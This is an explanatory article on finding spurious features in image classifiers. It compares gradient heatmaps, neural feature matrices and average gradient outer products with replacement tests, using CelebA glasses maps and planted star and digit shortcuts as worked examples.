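# Detecting spurious features in image classifiers with feature matrices and replacement tests

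## Spurious features and two ways of looking for them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". It receives the image as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three in a colour image, for red, green and blue). It then computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through layers of simple units. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines how strongly each unit responds to its inputs.

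A classifier learns to recognise a cow from examples, not from rules that someone writes down. Developers collect labelled images, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers match the labels. A network with enough weights could do this by memorising every image, so developers also keep back a test set of labelled images that are not used in training. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly is its test accuracy, the usual measure of how good it is.

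High test accuracy rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't show which part of the image the classifier used. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to what the label describes. A core feature is a pattern that belongs to what the label describes. For a lipstick classifier, the lips are a core feature and the eyes are a spurious one. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a lipstick classifier that relied on the eyes.

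### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Spurious features can go unnoticed because developers normally split one collection of labelled images at random into training and test sets, so both sets share the collection's regularities, including accidental ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which each image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, so each input pixel has its own weights. The network did very well on test images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

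At least three rules fit those training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Images that deliberately differ from the training set can distinguish these rules, but a test set from the same random split cannot, however large it is. For instance, randomising the size of the shapes would break the pixel-counting rule.

Real datasets have the same problem, but the causes are less tidy. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the detector could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

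Average accuracy can also hide a failure on images already in the test set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. The network was right on 94.8% of the whole test set, but when the researchers sorted the images into four groups by hair colour and gender, it was right on only 41.1% of the worst group. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or under 1%. A classifier could get every member of a group that small wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy. Sorting the images into groups exposes the failure, but Sagawa and colleagues could do this only because they already suspected that gender mattered.

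Developers often choose between candidate models by comparing them on a further set of held-out images, but this does not help much either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that those images often carry the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that uses the shortcut still looks good. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases survive even in very large data sets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after testing 194 public models that learn from images and text together, partly on the same pairing of hair colour and gender in CelebA.

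### Who decides what is spurious

The phrase "no meaningful connection" comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital tag in a hand X-ray used to estimate the patient's age. The tag has no clinical bearing on age, even if it appears in the X-ray of every young patient in the collection. They add that deciding whether a connection is meaningful ultimately takes domain expertise. A radiologist knows what the tag is, but the network receives only numbers, in which a tag that always accompanies young patients is at least as good a predictor as the bones.

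So predictive strength does not separate spurious features from genuine ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a data set of actors expressing emotions, features of the expression and features of the picture's surface appearance carry about the same amount of information about the label. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models that do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. Nothing in the familiar data favours one model over the others, so choosing between them requires further information about the task.

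Researchers do not fully agree on what that information should be. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. But Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that only 12 defined the term causally. The most common complaint about a correlation was that it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), followed by complaints that it is irrelevant to the task (104), harmful (80), or not something a human would use (53). Some papers included more than one of these complaints.

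The standards can conflict. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on grass will work on most new photographs of cows, even though grass is not part of a cow. Bell and Wang also discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, of a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The correct label is "tench", which makes only the fish relevant and the person background, though the photographer presumably did not see the person that way. They think spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what a developer or user wants. That seems right, and it means that a check for shortcuts can at best show that a classifier depends on some region. A person who understands the task has to judge whether it should.

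### Sensitivity

The cheapest evidence of dependence comes from the gradient. Take an image with just two pixels, whose brightness values x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a classifier computes its score for "star" as

S = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂

Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises this classifier's score by 0.02, while brightening the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. The gradient lists, for each input value, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly. Here it is (2, 0.5), so the classifier is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

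The gradient of a formula this simple is the same for every image, but a neural network's gradient varies from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, dealt with this by approximating the network's score near one particular image with a formula of the same kind as the one above. The pixels with the largest rates are then those where a small change affects the score the most. They drew the size of each pixel's rate as a brightness (for colour images, the largest of the pixel's three rates) to produce a heatmap, a picture that scores each pixel of one image by its importance to the classifier's output for that image. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network.

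Researchers have since invented dozens of other methods for making heatmaps, and these often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order. A heatmap also covers only one image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead pool the gradients from a whole data set into one matrix, which describes the classifier in general.

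Heatmaps and matrices of this kind provide evidence of sensitivity. This evidence is quick to get because the images change infinitesimally or not at all, but it may not match what happens under a large change. In the two-pixel example, if the first pixel is dark (x₁ = 0.1) and the second is bright (x₂ = 0.9), the score is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 0.2 and blacking out the second lowers it by 0.45, so the pixel with the smaller gradient contributes more.

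*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. An investor puts $100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into another that returns 10 times. An extra dollar would earn more in the second, but the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second contributes $10,000.

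### Intervention

The other way to look for spurious features is to change part of the test images and measure the effect on the classifier's accuracy or output. An ablation test removes a region by blanking it, blurring it or adding noise, while a replacement test swaps the region for content from another image. For example, if a classifier might be recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner, a tester can paste in a corner from a photograph without a tag. A large fall in accuracy is fairly direct evidence that the classifier was using something in that region.

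However, the result depends on how large a region the tester replaces and what they replace it with. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes across a photograph and recorded how the output changed. Only the larger squares picked out the main subject. Sarpong and Commey list common replacements, including zeros (black in most images), the average of the data, a sample from the training images and a blurred copy. Each gives "absent" a different meaning, and some of them produce pictures unlike anything in the training set. Testing every part of an image separately is also slow, and with some methods it can take hours for a single image.

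Sarpong and Commey warn against reading gradients as causal effects. This is slightly harsh, since a gradient does give the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. But dimming a hospital tag slightly is different from removing it, and an intervention gives more direct evidence of what the classifier would do without the tag.

These tests measure drops in accuracy, which can be stated in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. A drop from 90% to 60% is 30 percentage points, or one third of the original accuracy. Writing "30 points" avoids the ambiguity of "accuracy fell by 30%", which could also mean a relative drop.

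The seriousness of a drop in accuracy also depends on chance accuracy, which is how often a classifier would be right if it ignored the image and guessed. On a balanced test set, which has the same number of images in each class, chance accuracy is about 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. With two classes, a drop from 90% to 60% therefore removes 30 of the 40 points that the classifier had over guessing. On an unbalanced test set, a classifier can score well without using the image. If 90% of the portraits show dark hair, for example, always answering "dark" scores 90%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues avoided this in some of their CelebA experiments by discarding images from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size.

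Scores near chance also vary randomly. Guessing between two classes typically scores within about 5 percentage points of 50% on 100 images, and within about 1.6 on 1,000. Guessing does not explain a score well below chance. Each of Sagawa and colleagues' groups contains portraits with the same hair colour, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Their network identified hair colour correctly in only 41.1% of its worst group, so something in the pictures must have been pushing it towards the wrong answer.

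### Three questions for any check

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) lists what an auditor of a classifier usually wants to know: which shortcuts the classifier uses, which images they affect, where they appear in the image, and how they relate to the evidence the classifier should use. Whether a check can provide any of this information depends on three further questions, which correspond closely to three measures that Adebayo and colleagues devised.

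1. Does the check find a shortcut that is there? To answer this, researchers need to know the truth beforehand. The usual way is to plant a shortcut in the training images and confirm that the classifier has taken it.

2. Does it stay silent when there is none? Most heatmaps have a brightest spot, and so do those of a perfectly sound classifier. Cutting out an innocent region can lower accuracy too, merely because the picture now looks odd.

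3. Does it work when nobody has said what to look for? A replacement test needs a region to replace, so somebody must already have a suspicion. A heatmap needs no suspicion, but somebody has to look at it and realise that the bright patch is a problem. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished arthritis detector and has no idea that it relies on a hospital tag. If none of the X-rays she opens has a tag on it, no heatmap can highlight one.

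## The glasses classifier: what a feature matrix shows

Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduce their feature matrices, which describe a classifier as a whole, using a network that classifies whether the person in a CelebA portrait is wearing glasses. The example is convenient because there is little dispute about where in the picture the evidence should be.

The researchers trained two versions of a fully connected network. In one, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. In the other, they trained every layer. Both versions fitted the training images, but the one with a trained first layer had a significantly lower test error. The researchers then computed a matrix from each network's first-layer weights and drew the matrix's diagonal as an image. Only the image from the trained layer has the shape of a pair of glasses.

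The journal *Science* published a later version of this work in March 2024. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* explains to a general audience that the network selects the upper part of the face and discards the lower face and the hair. In it, Beaglehole says that with the team's formula "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". This is true in a narrower sense than it sounds, as the definitions show.

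### What the first layer amplifies

Let x be an image's list of d input values. Each of the k units in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies every value by a weight of its own and adds up the results. If W is the table of these weights, with one row for each unit and one column for each input value, then Wx is the list of the k sums. The neural feature matrix (NFM) of the layer is

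NFM = WᵀW

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The NFM has d rows and d columns, one for each input value. Its entry for inputs u and v is

W₁ᵤW₁ᵥ + W₂ᵤW₂ᵥ + … + WₖᵤWₖᵥ

On the diagonal, where u and v are the same input, each entry is the sum of that input's squared weights. It is zero if every unit gives the input zero weight and large if many units weight it heavily. The diagonal map shows these d numbers at their pixels' positions in the image. In the frozen network, all the weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so every pixel gets about the same value and no shape appears. Off the diagonal, an entry is positive if the units tend to give the two inputs weights of the same sign, and negative if the signs tend to be opposite.

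Inspecting the units one at a time would be less informative. The next layer can recombine the first layer's outputs, so two networks may divide the same work among their units quite differently. The NFM removes this arbitrariness. If the image changes by z, the first layer's sums change by Wz, and the squared length of that change is

|Wz|² = zᵀWᵀWz

So the NFM determines how strongly the layer amplifies any change to the image, and it leaves out how the units share the work.

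A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 input values, so the NFM has about 764 million entries. Radhakrishnan and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits to this size to keep the computation manageable.

### What changes the output

A pixel can have large first-layer weights and still have no effect on the answer, because later layers may cancel it out. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) covers the whole network. Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient. The outer product of a gradient with itself is the table of all products of two of its entries. For example, the two-pixel classifier with gradient (2, 0.5) has an outer product with 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places. The AGOP averages these tables over n images:

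A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For a network with several outputs, one adds up the tables for the separate outputs.

A short derivation, which Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, also give, shows what A measures. Choose a direction z, which is a list of d numbers that specifies how much to change each input, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Changing image xᵢ by a tiny multiple ε of z changes the output by about ε∇f(xᵢ)ᵀz. Now square this change and average it over the images:

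(1/n) Σᵢ (ε∇f(xᵢ)ᵀz)² = ε² zᵀ[(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ]z = ε² zᵀAz

Apart from the factor ε², zᵀAz is therefore the average squared response of the output to a small change in direction z.

Squaring the rates before averaging them keeps positive and negative rates from canceling. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the output at a rate of 1 in half the images and lowers it at a rate of 1 in the other half. The average rate is 0, which would suggest that the pixel is irrelevant, but the average squared rate is 1. Because squaring removes the sign, the diagonal map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel makes the answer "glasses" more or less likely.

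If z changes one input, zᵀAz is that input's entry on the diagonal. The diagonal map of the AGOP therefore shows how strongly the output responds, on average, when each pixel changes alone. The off-diagonal entries matter when pixels change together. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes an off-diagonal entry as the average similarity between the gradients for two inputs.

The other common picture is the top eigenvector, drawn as an image. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. The top eigenvector of the AGOP, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is also the direction z of length 1 that maximizes zᵀAz. It is the pattern of simultaneous brightening and darkening that changes the output most on average. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a large gap between the two largest eigenvalues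 on their CelebA tasks, so a single pattern accounts for much of those networks' sensitivity.

### An example by hand

Imagine a lipstick classifier that receives only two cues from each portrait, e from the eyes and l from the lips. Each cue is +1 or −1, and so is the true label, with both labels equally common. The lip cue always equals the label. The eye cue matches it in 90% of portraits. The classifier computes

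score = 3e + l

and answers "lipstick" if the score is positive. Since the eye cue has three times the weight, the score always has the same sign as e. The classifier is therefore right 90% of the time, although it receives a cue that would make it right every time.

The gradient is (3, 1) for every portrait, which gives this AGOP:

| | e | l |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | 9 | 3 |
| **l** | 3 | 1 |

The weights are 3 and 1, but the diagonal values are their squares, 9 and 1. Squaring exaggerates the dominant region, so a faint patch on a diagonal map may be worth checking. The top eigenvector keeps the original proportions, since it is (3, 1) scaled to length 1, or about (0.95, 0.32). The other eigenvector points along (1, −3) and has an eigenvalue of zero, because raising e by 1 and lowering l by 3 does not change the score.

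In a replacement test, every portrait gets the lips of one donor. If the donor has l = +1, the score becomes 3e + 1, which still has the sign of e, so accuracy stays at 90%. A donor with l = −1 also leaves accuracy at 90%. If every portrait instead gets the eyes of a donor with e = +1, the score becomes 3 + l, which is either 4 or 2. The classifier then always answers "lipstick" and is right 50% of the time.

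Both checks point to the eyes here, though they can disagree even in models this small. But the matrix doesn't predict the size of the drop in accuracy. The entry for the lips is 1, yet fixing the lips doesn't reduce accuracy at all. Changing l from +1 to −1 lowers the score, for example from 4 to 2, but never by enough to change an answer.

The AGOP calculation also didn't use the labels. If the eye cue matched the label in only 60% of portraits, accuracy would fall to 60%, but the matrix would not change.

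### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The classifier above has a single layer, with W = (3, 1), so its NFM is identical to its AGOP. Nothing in the definitions makes this true of a deep network. The first-layer NFM depends only on the first layer's weights, while the AGOP depends on every layer and on the images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that training brings the two together. Their Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one adopts as a starting point) applies to every layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix, h is its input and ∇ₕf is the gradient of the network's output with respect to h, then after training

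WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₕf(xᵢ) ∇ₕf(xᵢ)ᵀ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If this holds for the first layer, the glasses in the weights are also a picture of what changes the network's answer.

The simplest case has a short proof. Write the network as f(x) = g(Bx), where B contains the first-layer weights and g is everything after them. Train it on a single image x with label y, using the squared error and starting from B = 0. A step of gradient descent with step size η adds

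η (y − g(Bx)) ∇g(Bx) xᵀ

to B. Whatever the values in front, this is a column of numbers multiplied by the row xᵀ. B starts at zero and only ever receives terms of this form, so at every step B = axᵀ for some column a. The NFM is then

BᵀB = x(aᵀa)xᵀ = |a|² xxᵀ

The gradient of f at any image x′ is Bᵀ∇g(Bx′) = x(aᵀ∇g(Bx′)). This is x times a number c, so its outer product with itself is c²xxᵀ. Both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ, as the ansatz requires.

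A classifier trained on one image is useless, of course, and its diagonal map is merely that image with every value squared. With many training images, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the same proportionality after one step from zero, provided that g(0) is zero and its gradient there is not. This case reveals more about the glasses picture. The first step sets every row of B to a multiple of

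y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

If the labels are +1 and −1 and the classes are equally large, this sum is proportional to the average portrait with glasses minus the average portrait without. The diagonal map is then the squared difference between those two averages at each pixel. Glasses should appear in it, but so should anything else that differs on average between the two groups, even if it is unrelated to glasses. Ordinary training continues for many more steps, which can strengthen or weaken these early features.

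The researchers also proved versions of the ansatz for the settings below, all in the limit of infinitely many units per layer. A linear network only multiplies and adds, while a ReLU network also replaces each negative sum with zero.

| Network | Training | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two layers | First layer only, starting from zero | Any number |
| Linear, two layers | Both layers, with the first starting from zero | Two |
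| ReLU, two layers | First layer only, starting from random weights; second-layer weights all equal and fixed | Any number |
| ReLU, any depth | First layer, starting from zero; random later layers, redrawn after the step | One |
| ReLU, any depth | Later layers redrawn at every step; updates computed as if the output were zero | Any number |

The ReLU results use an average over random inputs instead of the training images, and the last result is about the change in the weights at each step. People don't normally train deep networks in any of these settings, so the results make the ansatz plausible but don't establish that it holds for the glasses classifier.

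Radhakrishnan and colleagues later refined the statement by proving that in a two-layer linear network the NFM can equal the square root of the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues extended this to linear networks with L layers, where the NFM equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. Their theorem assumes gradient descent in infinitely small steps and starting weights balanced between neighbouring layers.

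A power of this kind changes only the eigenvalues, so the top eigenvector stays the same. It can change the diagonal map, but only slightly when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, as on the CelebA tasks. Tansley and colleagues also constructed nonlinear networks for which no power makes the ansatz hold. *K-Inverse-RFM* states the ansatz more loosely, as a high correlation between the matrices.

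Researchers have only partly explained why ordinary training should produce the agreement. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, proved that a related alignment arises with high probability in certain high-dimensional settings. They also designed a training rule that greatly increases the agreement in any given layer. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), which Belkin co-wrote, derives an alternative to the ansatz from first principles. This alternative applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, as long as training penalises large weights.

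### How well the matrices agree

For practical purposes the measurements matter more than the proofs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers (the layers before the output) on five CelebA tasks and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They found these correlations between each layer's NFM and the corresponding AGOP:

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | 5 o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
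|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.777 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

The first layer matters most in a search for shortcuts, because only its matrices have a row for each pixel value. Later layers take their inputs from earlier units, which have no fixed place in the picture. On the CelebA tasks, the first-layer correlations run from 0.970 to 0.998, so the two matrices are nearly interchangeable there. The agreement is less consistent in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.69 for glasses in layer 3 and 0.60 for SVHN in layer 5. On 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. With four other activation functions in place of ReLU, the median still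 exceeded 0.65 in every layer.

However, similarity can be high even before training. Tansley and colleagues trained a network with five linear layers and compared its NFM with the matching power of the AGOP. Their cosine similarity, which like correlation is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. Radhakrishnan and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting each layer's starting weights from its final weights before computing the NFM. They also correlated the trained matrices with the initial ones. In the first layer, the correlations were below 0.001 on the CelebA tasks and about 0.01 on SVHN, so the structure in the trained matrix came from training.

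The subtraction requires the network's starting weights, which an auditor who receives a finished network usually doesn't have. Without it, large random starting weights would add a fairly even grey background to the NFM's diagonal map. In the tabular experiments, smaller starting weights gave better agreement. The AGOP is the safer choice for an audit, since it requires only the finished classifier, its gradients and some images.

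More evidence comes from a model without layers. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a variant called a recursive feature machine (RFM), which measures the squared distance between two images x and x′ as

(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

The algorithm starts with a matrix M that gives all inputs equal weight when measuring the distance between examples. It fits a predictor using this distance, computes the predictor's average gradient outer product (AGOP), replaces M with the AGOP and repeats. On twelve CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of the final M had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the top eigenvector of the neural feature matrix (NFM) from a neural network's first layer.

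The diagonals also agreed, with correlations above 0.8 on the tasks the researchers compared. The diagonals for glasses and for mustaches had a correlation of only 0.110, so two mostly dark maps of a face do not necessarily agree this well.

The researchers then kept only the 1.42% of pixels with the largest values on the RFM's glasses map and retrained the RFM on those. Its test accuracy rose from 90.92% to 94.06%, so the highlighted pixels contain enough information to recognise glasses. The result doesn't show that the original model used only those pixels, because the retrained RFM is a different model. It also doesn't show that the pixels are the right ones, since pixels that capture a shortcut could also give high accuracy.

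### One matrix instead of many heatmaps

Each entry on the AGOP's diagonal is the squared gradient at one pixel, averaged over every image in the data set. Apart from the treatment of colour, squaring and averaging the gradient heatmaps of Simonyan and colleagues gives the same result. The full matrix also contains the relations between pixels, which a heatmap leaves out.

Averaging keeps the auditor from drawing conclusions from a few unusual pictures, but it can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose 1% of images contain a logo, and the output responds to that spot at a rate of 3 in those images and 0 in the others. The average squared rate is 0.09, compared with 1 for a pixel to which the output responds at a rate of 1 in every image, so the logo would be barely visible beside that pixel. On the heatmap of a single image with the logo, the logo would be the brighter of the two.

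The first-layer NFM has a different advantage in that it requires only weights, not images. If the detector were fully connected and the hospital tags had always been in the same corner of the training images, Adebayo and colleagues' engineer could in principle see a patch of large weights in that corner without having any tagged X-rays.

### Why the faces must line up

Each value on a diagonal map belongs to a position in the frame, such as row 40 and column 30, rather than to a part of the face. The difference hardly matters for CelebA because its faces are available in aligned form. MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with five marked landmarks and 40 yes-or-no attributes per image, and offers an aligned and cropped version. In that version, the same few pixels fall on the left eye in nearly every portrait, so a large value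 there can be read as a value for the left eye.

In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show a cow in one picture and the sky in the next. Suppose a classifier relies on a one-pixel mark, and its output responds at a rate of 1 to the pixel where the mark is and 0 to every other pixel. If the mark is equally likely to be at any of 100 positions, the average response at each position is 0.01. The map of these averages is an even grey, although the classifier depends on the mark in every image.

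SVHN falls in between. A photograph may show several digits, and the correct label is the one in the centre. The diagonal maps of both the neural network and the RFM highlight the central columns. This is useful because a classifier that relied on the neighbouring digits would be making a mistake. But the digits vary in shape and size, so the map doesn't show which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

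Even with perfect alignment, the diagonal shows only where the classifier is sensitive, not what it responds to there. Glasses wearers may be older on average, so a classifier that relied on wrinkles around the eyes could produce a bright region in much the same place as one that relied on frames. Wrinkles are a less likely explanation for this network because the bright region has the distinct outline of a pair of glasses, but they would remain plausible if the region were a vaguer patch.

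### A version for convolutional networks

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which don't have separate weights for each pixel. They use filters, small sets of weights that each cover a patch of the image, and apply every filter at every position. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, adapted the ansatz to this design. W now has one row for each filter, so WᵀW relates the values within a single patch. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image, it has just 27 rows and columns. The matching AGOP takes the gradient for each patch separately and adds up the outer products over all images i and all positions p:

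WᵀW ∝ Σᵢ Σₚ ∇ₚf(xᵢ) ∇ₚf(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇ₚf is the list of rates for the input values in the patch at position p.

The researchers tested this on the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, standard networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.9 in most cases, including every layer of AlexNet and of one VGG model. It was lower in the ResNets before training than after. Larger patches slightly reduced the agreement in smaller networks. The researchers also proved the relation for one step of gradient descent from zero, under some assumptions about the later layers.

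Since the sum runs over all positions, it no longer matters whether the cow stands on the left or the right. But the sum also removes the position information that made the glasses map useful. A patch matrix has no row for the corner of the image, so it can't show that a classifier depends on a tag in that corner.

The first-layer matrix mostly captures sensitivity to edges, the boundaries between light and dark areas. Beaglehole and colleagues showed how general this is by training kernel machines on SVHN's 32 by 32 pixel images of house numbers and applying the resulting patch matrices to 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. The matrices picked out the edges there too, although the photographs had completely different contents. The result is attractive as an account of how networks come to detect edges, but discouraging for an audit, because a matrix that works equally well on house numbers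 and animals can't be very specific to either task. Sensitivity to edges also can't show whether a classifier relies on hospital tags or bones, since both have edges.

Beaglehole and colleagues turn the patch matrix M back into a picture. For each patch v of a chosen image, they compute |M^½v|, the square root of vᵀMv, and place the value at the patch's centre. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, the result emphasises objects and their edges. But the picture again describes only one image, and at the first layer it is bright wherever there is an edge, whether or not the edge affects the label.

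An auditor can also compute the ordinary AGOP of a convolutional network, with one row for each input value, because the formula only needs a gradient. This matrix retains information about position in the image, but the images must again be aligned.

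## Planted digits and stars: testing the matrix against a known shortcut

The glasses map looks right, but there is no independent record of which pixels that network used. A stricter test needs a shortcut whose position the researchers know in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran three such tests. In one, they joined a handwritten digit to every photograph, and in the other two, they drew a small star in the corner. All three used fully connected ReLU networks.

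| | Digits | Star, 1,000 images | Star, 553 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Training method | SGD | SGD | Adam |
| Step size | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Images per step | 128 | 128 | all |
| Spread of first-layer starting weights (standard deviation) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates the weights after each small random batch of images. Adam is a variant that scales each weight's step separately. The two deeper networks had 64 units in each hidden layer and were trained to minimise the squared error.

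### Digits beside photographs

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The researchers joined one image from each to make 50,000 pictures of 32 by 64 pixels, in which the digit identifies the class of the photograph, and kept a fifth of them for validation. After training, the diagonal map of the first-layer NFM (the summed squared weights for each pixel) was bright mainly on the digit. The NFM's correlation with the AGOP, which measures what changes the output, was 0.85, lower than on the CelebA tasks, but both matrices highlight the same half of the picture.

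However, a network may not use a planted cue. Both halves of the picture predict the label, so the network could have learned either or both. The evidence that it learned the digit comes from the NFM and the AGOP, which are what the experiment is meant to test. Swapping the digits between test images would have provided separate evidence, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues report no replacement test for the digits or the stars.

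Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), who invented the task, ran a replacement test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Pictures in one class joined a zero to a car, and pictures in the other joined a one to a truck. They trained four standard convolutional networks, then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. When they replaced the digits, the networks' scores ranked the two classes no better than chance, but replacing the photographs hardly changed the scores. The photographs were not too difficult to learn, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from.

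This makes it very likely that the fully connected network also used the digit, though it is a different kind of network and its task had more classes. It doesn't confirm the map in detail, and some of the digit shape may come from how SGD updates the weights. SGD changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so if black is encoded as zero, the weights for the black margins around the digits stay at their tiny starting values whatever the network learns. The informative contrast is therefore between the digit's strokes and the photograph, not between the strokes and their margins.

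### A star in the corner

For the next test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks from STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. They drew a star in the upper left corner of each photograph, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a box 7 pixels wide and 8 tall, which covers 0.6% of the image. The diagonal map showed the star and almost nothing else.

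The first step of training suggests why. As with the glasses, when training starts from zero, this step weights each pixel by the sum of its values across the pictures, counting one class as positive and the other as negative. Suppose there are 500 trucks and 500 planes, and a star pixel is 1 in every truck picture and 0 in every plane picture. Its sum is 500. An ordinary pixel might average 0.5 in the trucks and 0.6 in the planes, for a sum of 250 − 300 = −50. The map squares these values, so the star pixel is 100 times as bright as the ordinary one.

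This is about the easiest case for a per-pixel map, because the star is small, stays in the same place and always indicates the correct class. It would be fainter on the map if it moved around the frame or sometimes had the wrong colour. Finding the star shows that the method works under good conditions, but not how much worse they can get before it fails.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the network relies solely on the star, but the map better supports the conclusion that it relies mainly on the star. Suppose the 9,160 pixels outside the box each have a tenth of a star pixel's weight. Each would be a hundredth as bright as a star pixel and look black on the map. But their squared weights would add up to about 92 times that of a single star pixel, compared with at most 56 times for the whole star. A replacement test changes all of those pixels at once, so it could reveal a combined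 influence that is too faint to see in individual pixels. Another useful control would be a network trained with stars of random colour. If the star's corner stayed dark on that network's map, it would show that the method ignores conspicuous marks that carry no information.

### A shortcut that raises test accuracy

The last of the three experiments used images of 500 planes and only 53 trucks, again with a star whose colour gives the class. (The star is white or black in the paper's main text and yellow or black in its appendix.) The researchers kept a fifth of the 553 images for validation, leaving about 442 for training. The test set had 800 images of each class, also with stars.

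The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy stayed at about 80% and the NFM showed no star. As training continued, the star appeared in the NFM and test accuracy rose to 99.38%, or 10 mistakes in 1,600 images.

Researchers call such a late improvement grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which training accuracy reaches 100% early and test accuracy catches up only much later. In the standard examples, the delay ends when the model finds the correct rule. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking in recursive feature machines (RFMs), the kernel machines that reuse their own AGOP, when they are trained to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59.

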